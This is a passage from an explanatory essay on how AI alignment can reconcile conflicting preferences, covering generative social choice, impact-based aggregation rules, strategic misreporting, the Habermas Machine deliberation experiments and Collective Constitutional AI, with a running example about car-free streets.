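Suppose a process must choose a slate of five statements for 100 people. It looks for a statement and a group of 20 people that make the least satisfied person in the group as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats with the remaining 80. The language model writes statements for a set of people and predicts how well each person would think a statement captures their view.

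If the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants. And if everyone in a group large enough to deserve a statement (here, 20 people) would rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, at least one of them has been assigned a statement they rate at or above that level. This holds for any statement someone could write, not just those on a list.

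The guarantee has two weaknesses. It requires only one member of the group to reach the level in question, so the others may still be poorly represented. It also depends on the length of the slate. If X, Y and Z are the only possible statements, a slate of four has to include Z, because each statement then stands for 25 per cent of people and the minority makes up 30 per cent. With a slate of three, each statement stands for a third of people, so the minority is too small for the guarantee to apply.

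Real language models do these jobs imperfectly. Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion policy and had GPT-4o predict how they would rate statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two cases had different ratings, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was bad at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that step.

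The researchers then produced five statements and recruited another 100 people to judge them. They matched these people to the statements in equal groups. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is a good result on a very divisive topic, but these ratings are for the statement closest to each participant's own view, so they don't show that participants would accept a policy based on any of the other four.

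Giving each statement the same space can also mislead readers about how many people hold each view. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), varies the length of statements so that more common opinions get more space. An assistant could use such a slate to explain what residents think about car-free streets, though the council would still have to decide whether to close any streets to cars.

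### Calculating who gains and who loses

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from a model's effects on people instead of its parameters. They describe each answer by a list of features and each person n by a list of weights, θ_n, that says how much the person values each feature. A model's impact ψ is also a list. It states how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver, on average, than a coin toss between the two available answers would:

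ψ = E[α · (p − ½)]

where α is the difference in features between two answers and p is the probability that the model chooses the first. Person n's benefit is then θ_n · ψ, the sum of each weight times the corresponding impact.

Suppose a model's choices deliver 0.3 more car access and 0.1 less safety than a coin toss. A motorist who gives car access a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.2 gains 0.28. A parent with the opposite weights loses 0.04, so she would be better off with the coin toss.

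The advantage of this description is mathematical. Benefits depend on a model's parameters in a complicated way, but they are linear in its impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set. Finding the model with the largest total benefit therefore becomes a linear optimisation problem, which is one of the easiest kinds to solve. A limit on harm is just one more linear condition:

maximise Σ w_n θ_n · ψ, subject to θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n for every person n

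where w_n is the weight that person n has in the total and b_n is the lowest benefit the designer will accept for that person. If every b_n is 0, nobody does worse than with a coin toss. Raising a common floor as high as possible gives the worst-off rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. It can also apply to the average preferences of a group, although some members could then still be harmed.

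They measure one participant's effect on another by leaving someone out:

Γ(n, m) = benefit to m when n takes part − benefit to m when n doesn't

A negative value means that n's participation harms m. A designer can use this idea as the opposite of a floor, to limit how much including one person may harm everyone else. The measure usually describes effects among participants, so to apply it to a cyclist who has no part in training the motorists' model, someone would have to find out what she wants.

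### What happened with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these ideas on people's choices about four questions: who should receive a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and which of two chatbot replies is better. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers estimated each person's weights and calculated the outcomes under different rules, without training new language models.

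On the chatbot data, ordinary RLHF, the rule that maximises total benefit, and letting a randomly chosen person decide all left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a floor on each person's benefit prevented this, but the average benefit fell as the floor rose. Most of this fall came from a small number of people whose preferences were so hard to accommodate that including one of them made nearly everyone else worse off. Supporters of floors would therefore have to defend protecting a few people from harm even when this leaves the rest worse off.

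The table shows how much of the best achievable total is lost when a random person decides. It also shows how well estimates of Γ from one half of each person's choices agreed with those from the other half, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Subject | Total benefit lost | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7 per cent | 0.90 |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0 per cent | 0.39 |
| Donated food | 31.0 per cent | 0.46 |
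| Car accidents | 41.8 per cent | 0.08 |

The last column is a reason for caution. The data can't reliably show who harms whom, except for kidneys, about which each person had answered hundreds of questions. The method also assumes that the chosen features capture what people care about. The researchers used 15 features for the chatbot replies and don't claim that 15 would be enough in practice. As in Ali and colleagues' experiment, nobody asked participants whether they would prefer the resulting model.

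### When people don't answer honestly

All these rules rely on people's answers, and some reward dishonest ones. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three evaluators who would honestly rate a reply 6, 6 and 3. If developers use the mean, the reply gets a 5. The third evaluator, who thinks that is too high, can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. If developers use the median, the reply gets a 6 whether or not the third evaluator lies.

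The median prevents this kind of lie by ignoring how far an outvoted person's rating is from the median, but a minority may want that distance to count. In the example with X, Y and Z, the median resident belongs to the majority, so X has the highest median. The median can also be manipulated if someone votes more than once. If the third evaluator opens two more accounts and rates the reply 3 with each, the ratings become 6, 6, 3, 3 and 3, and the median falls from 6 to 3.

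The worst-off rule is especially easy to exploit. If the majority falsely claims to value both Y and Z at 0, its favourite, X, has the highest minimum and wins. The Nash product has a similar weakness. A single rating of 0 reduces the whole product to 0, so either group could veto any answer. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport, though doing so successfully may be harder when they don't know how others will vote.

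Letting a random person decide each question removes the incentive to lie, since a lie could only make that person's own choice worse. Over many conversations, the city's assistant would give X 70 per cent of the time and Z the other 30 per cent, which is distributional pluralism. The average benefit would be 8.2 for the majority and 1.9 for the minority, compared with 8 and 3 if the assistant always gave Y. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case this method loses almost all of the achievable benefit. That happens when a few people care intensely about something that nearly everyone else slightly opposes.

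They also prove that ordinary RLHF acts like this random method under certain conditions. One is that annotators always choose the answer they prefer. If they sometimes choose at random when they care little, someone can gain influence by answering more decisively than they feel. The proof also assumes that the finished model gives each of two answers about as often as annotators chose it. Developers often train the model more aggressively, which makes it almost certain to give the answer that a slim majority preferred.

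### What a rule can't decide

A voting rule needs voters, and Conitzer and colleagues discuss several ways to choose them from the people a system will affect: drawing a representative sample, as for a citizens' assembly, holding an election, or letting people delegate their vote. Small children, and perhaps animals, would need someone to speak for them. In work on representative social choice, Qiu calculates how large a sample has to be and finds that a model with a wider range of possible behaviour needs a larger one. But a developer who samples only members of the motorists' association won't learn what cyclists think, however large the sample.

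The outcome depends on the options as well as the voters. Suppose someone writes a fourth answer, W, which the majority values at 9 and the minority at 5. The weighted sum, the Nash product and the worst-off rule all pick W, so the rules no longer conflict. These rules can only choose among existing answers, but a language model can suggest new ones, as in generative social choice, and so can people who talk to each other before they vote.

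Finally, someone has to decide how much outsiders count. Suppose the residents in the example are instead 100 members of the motorists' association, split 70 to 30 as before. Another 50 cyclists outside the association value X at 0, Y at 2 and Z at 8. The weighted sum picks X if the cyclists don't count or if each counts half as much as a member, but it picks Z if they count equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already sets such weights through its choice of annotators, usually without discussion. Their method shows the consequences of the weights, but they leave open who should set them.

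## Can deliberation and public input reconcile them?

A voting rule treats people's views and the options as fixed, but discussion can change both. In the example of the city's assistant, the voting rules gave different results until someone wrote a fourth answer that suited both groups better. Deliberation is one way to look for such answers. Researchers have trained models to draft statements that a divided group might accept, and AI companies have asked the public to help write the rules for their models.

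### Drafting a statement for a divided group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, worked with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from the AI laboratory DeepMind. They recruited people in the United Kingdom, in groups of four or five, and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The system they trained works in four steps:

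1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. The language model reads the opinions and writes 16 draft statements.
3. A reward model reads one person's opinion and one draft at a time, and predicts how far that person would agree with the draft.
4. A formula combines the predictions for each draft, and the group sees the draft with the highest result.

The formula is

W_α = [ (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

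where u_i is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality. When α is 0, the result is the average. As α approaches 1, the formula ranks drafts by their Nash product, and as α grows without limit, it ranks them by their lowest score. These are the three rules that each chose a different answer for the city's assistant.

The choice of formula did not reliably change people's average agreement or the lowest agreement in a group. Perhaps the 16 drafts were too similar for the formulas to pick very different ones.

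Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70 per cent of the time. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 per cent of the time, although those members had been stating their own views rather than looking for agreement. In 40.8 per cent of cases where a question had split a group, everyone in the group at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements.

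The researchers secretly left some people's opinions out of the drafting. These people agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but thought them about as well written. The statements therefore reflected the particular opinions the model had read and weren't just bland enough to please everyone. The people left out belonged to the same randomly mixed groups as the others, so a cyclist left out of a motorists' discussion would probably agree even less with the result.

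A model's draft of a group statement can omit a view that most of the group holds. In one published example, three people discussed speed limits. One wanted lower limits, another wanted to reduce some limits in built-up areas, and the third was mainly satisfied. The model wrote that the group believed current limits were appropriate but wanted stricter enforcement and more education about speeding. It didn't mention reducing any limits, although two of the three had asked for that.

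### The Habermas Machine

The successor to this system takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups usually had five members, who never spoke to each other directly. For each question, they went through this cycle:

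1. **Opinions.** Everyone spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. **Drafts.** The language model writes many possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the ones to show.
3. **Ranking.** Members rank the statements they see, and a real election picks the winner.
4. **Critique.** Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winner or how to improve it.
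5. **Revision.** The model writes new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Members rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A cycle takes about 15 minutes. Unlike the 2022 system, this one doesn't have to compare how strongly two people feel, because both elections use rankings. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

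To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the system could revise a statement after critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

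A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary calls this higher perceived fairness, but the panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

In three sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might like a revision simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the model sometimes didn't receive them. Members still ranked statements higher when the model had received their critiques.

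### Who changed their minds?

Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their positions before and after the discussion. They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

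In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. Drafting a common statement therefore seems to bring views together in a way that reading other people's opinions doesn't. This may not require an AI model, though, because views converged by a similar amount where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's.

The minority had more weight in the revised statements than its share of the group would suggest. The researchers converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and estimated how much each side contributed to a statement. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which suggests that its critiques had an effect. The method is approximate, since the lists of numbers accounted for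 only 41 per cent of the variation in people's own ratings of where they stood.

But people tended to move towards the majority's view. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A cyclist in a group of motorists might therefore see her objection in the final text and still end up with fewer allies. People could have moved because the majority had better arguments or because they like to conform, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

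### Does the mediator steer the discussion?

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion across the groups shifted in the same direction on five of them, but did not change on Brexit. For example, support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population, from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42 to 57 per cent for encouraging national pride.

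If separate groups move the same way, they may have found the same good arguments, or the model that all of them used may have pushed them that way. To test the second explanation, Tessler and colleagues measured how often the statements leaned towards one side of a group's typical opinion. This did not significantly predict how many people moved to that side. The result is evidence against a strong slant in the statements, but the test could have missed a weak one. The test also didn't cover the choice of questions, which a language model generated from examples. The researchers then removed any questions that might provoke offensive comments.

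Members could vote only on the drafts they saw. Several of the system's builders acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that it had no mechanism for making the drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact copies. They add that the reward model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. Someone whose views the model predicts inaccurately has less influence in the simulated election without knowing it. The builders suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

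Participants can also exaggerate their opinions to try to steer the outcome, just as they can with ratings. The 2026 paper does not establish how often people would do this if a real decision were at stake.

Some critics object to the goal itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he didn't think people should organise discussion around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule each contain a view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also argue that such technical solutions take politics out of public decisions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation, but members of these groups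 never met.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can describe where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This would answer much of the objection if the system reliably wrote such statements, but its predecessor's statement about speed limits shows that a model can also write "we believe" when the group's members disagree.

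### From five people to a city

AI mediation is attractive mainly because it might work for thousands of people, whereas five can deliberate without a machine. Its builders propose working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could check the statements at every stage.

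The builders present this as a proposal that needs testing. The result could depend on who sits together. Suppose 100 of the residents use wheelchairs. If each sits at a different table, every table may leave out a concern that only one member raised, and it will be missing from all later stages. If they sit together at ten tables, those tables' statements will probably be about access. The builders also warn that a system seeking the approval of a very large group might produce short, bland statements.

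A faster mediator doesn't save participants much time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This proposal brings back the problem of whether an AI represents people faithfully, and those people wouldn't be there to object if it didn't.

People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even an unbiased mediator will produce an unrepresentative result.

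### Asking the public to write a model's rules

While the Habermas Machine writes a statement about one question, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public for general rules that a model would apply to every question. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran the project together. It built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A language model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace many of the human choices used in RLHF.

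The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who, as a group, resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company's data didn't allow them to balance the sample by race. They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because such people had given poor data in a pilot.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

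To choose among these, they used a score called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the score for a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

This score resembles the Nash product, but both groups count equally whatever their size. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386, which add up to more than the stated total of 1,002. Suppose 98 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B agree with one statement, while 86 per cent of each group agree with another. The first has slightly more support overall, at 88 per cent, but it scores 0.69 and the second scores 0.74. Only the second would enter the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723.

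*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score prevents group A from overruling group B, but it doesn't protect a smaller minority within either group. If 3 per cent of each group are disabled and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.94.

The organisers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would have the same number of distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95, and training would work as usual. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues list these as subjective decisions. They also gave every principle the same weight, although some probably mattered more to people than others, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

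### What the public's rules changed

About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. These were the results on four measures:

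| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3 per cent | 72.4 per cent |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6 per cent | 85.2 per cent |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness, from human comparisons | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores. A gap of 22 points means that one model wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, so even this difference is small. It is also unclear which model the gap favours, because the score appears as harmfulness in the paper's table but as harmlessness in the text, where the stated conclusion is that people found Anthropic's version slightly more helpful.

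The public model improved most clearly on a test of social stereotypes, showing less bias in all nine categories. The reduction for disability was among the largest, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

On OpinionQA, however, the public model's answers matched Americans' opinions less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. A model that follows the rules people want can therefore score lower on tests that compare its opinions with theirs.

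### Listening to smaller groups

In a representative sample of 1,000, a community that makes up 2 per cent of the population has about 20 members, and their views will rarely decide a vote. STELA, a method that Bergman and colleagues published in 2024, starts with such communities instead. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) explains that it uses deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to find out what norms they want AI to follow.

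A focus group lets people explain a concern that nobody thought to put on a ballot. For instance, a wheelchair user might say that an assistant that calls a street "accessible" should say whether its kerbs are lowered. But a few conversations can't show how common a view is within the community. STELA collects norms, but it doesn't settle what to do when two communities want opposite things.

Another approach is to ask people which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Klingefjord and colleagues, proposes recording these judgments in a moral graph. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to sell the family car. One value might be respecting what he already wants, and another might be helping him think about who else depends on the car. If participants judge the second value wiser, the graph gains an arrow from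 the first to the second. In a different situation, such as choosing a paint colour, the arrow could point the other way.

This gives a model more guidance than a list of principles without situations. It also gives people a reason to look beyond their own side, since a motorist can recognise another value as wiser than the one he started with. But people may disagree about wisdom as much as anything else, and their combined judgments could form a Condorcet cycle.

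Klingefjord and colleagues also favor this approach because of how models could affect outsiders. They argue that powerful models that follow only their operators' intentions will obey even when that means creating addictive products or waging war, while models trained on people's values might look for solutions that benefit everyone. Whether they would depends on whose values are included in the graph.

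### What companies did with the results

The model trained on the public constitution was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The company chose that principle from the public's list and was free to leave out the others.

In 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in how people could democratically decide the rules for AI systems. The recipients included teams working on generative social choice and on an early version of the moral graph. In January 2024 OpenAI announced its own team to build on the results.

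In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a larger exercise, called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries judged possible answers to contested prompts, and OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't. Unlike most such experiments, this one affected a text that guides a company's products. But a change to the text doesn't show how much the models' behaviour changed, and OpenAI decided which suggestions to adopt.

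In 2026, Bell and colleagues built a constitution from two existing datasets, one of survey answers about how AI should behave and one of annotators' written reasons for preferring one reply to another. A language model rewrote these as principles, an algorithm grouped similar ones, and the model summarised each group. Survey participants preferred the result to a constitution inferred mostly from choices between replies without stated reasons, although models trained on the two scored about the same on standard tests. The method is cheap and could cover millions of people. However, the annotators were explaining their choices rather than proposing rules for everyone, and nobody in the original datasets could respond to the resulting principles.

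### Do agreed rules settle actual cases?

Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* agreed to a surprising extent. Group-aware consensus averaged 0.64 across all 275 statements, and most statements had a clear majority for or against them. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But participants may have agreed because statements such as "AI should be respectful" are easy to accept, even for people who would disagree about how to apply them. The organisers did not show participants examples of how a model would behave under each rule, and they list this as something they could improve.

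The trained model's answers show how much a principle's effect depends on how it is applied. The public constitution includes a principle that the model should be as unbiased and objective as possible, whatever the topic. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model explained the evidence that it was real. When asked for political opinions, it more often declined to answer. Huang and colleagues think both responses fit the principle, which seems right, but the principle doesn't specify which questions are factual and which are matters of opinion. If a resident asks whether car-free streets reduce accidents, motorists may consider the answer an opinion even though cyclists consider it a fact.

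Razeghi reports that Buyl and colleagues found disagreement even when all the relevant principles pointed to the same reply. The order of priority among the same principles also varied in practice from one dataset to another. Whoever labels the data therefore has considerable power that isn't visible in the written constitution. Buyl and colleagues call this "alignment-washing", because a model can appear to follow agreed principles when annotators' unstated judgments decided many of the cases.

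It would help to measure whether a model does what its constitution says. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to do this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a particular principle. Razeghi adds that tests on fixed pairs of replies can't show how often a model would ask a question or refuse when it writes its own answer. Organizers could also ask participants about specific cases as well as principles, as OpenAI did in 2025. People who agree on "be unbiased" could then find out whether they also agree on the answer about accidents.

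### Participation washing

Critics call a public consultation "participation washing" when it makes a company's decisions look democratic but leaves the company in control of them. That criticism is partly fair here. Anthropic and its partner chose the sample, the first statements, the voting method and the number of principles. Google DeepMind's researchers decided which questions the groups could discuss. None of these exercises required a company to adopt what participants had agreed on.

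Huang and colleagues write that invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will" to justify a model's principles carries a responsibility, and avoid claiming that their participants represent the will of the American public. They published the anonymised votes and the code, so outsiders can check what a different cut-off would have produced. They acknowledge that the public had no input into how a company is run, and that their work could do harm if it distracted people from that question.

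The builders of the Habermas Machine say in their 2026 paper that its statements are proposals for people to accept or reject, not binding policies. That is a sensible limit for an experimental system. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants about an issue, so a city would need to inform them separately before relying on the result. The British assembly left out the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies usually hear.

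These replies address the charge of deception better than the charge of keeping control. A company could address both by announcing beforehand which decision it was handing over, then publishing the proposals it rejected and why it rejected them. The lower bias scores suggest that public advice can improve a model even when it isn't binding, but non-binding advice doesn't give people authority over the model.

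### Were outsiders consulted?

None of these exercises set out to consult people affected by a model built for someone else. *Collective Constitutional AI* came closest in one respect, because it recruited from the general public rather than only from users. But its screening removed people who hadn't heard much about generative AI, and they can still lose a planning dispute to someone who uses it. People outside the United States who use Claude or are affected by its use also had no vote. STELA's participants spoke for communities that AI developers often overlook, but those communities are not necessarily the opponents of a group that has its own model.

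The 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine acknowledges that a deliberation may affect far more people than take part in it, and expresses the hope that larger deliberations will narrow the gap. But making a deliberation larger won't be enough if only the association's members are invited.

The association could adapt the same cycle so that its members write the first draft of their model's rules, and cyclists, bus passengers and the council's planning officers write critiques. The critics might accept that the model argues for cars but ask that it never invent residents or send more than one letter per member. Members would then vote on a revision, and the critics might vote separately on the rules that affect them.

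This would take time, and the association may see no reason to give its opponents a say. The 2026 paper describes a precedent from outside AI. When Americans objected to the rules for allocating donated kidneys, everyone affected was invited to contribute to public consultations. The process took 20 years, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the new rules.
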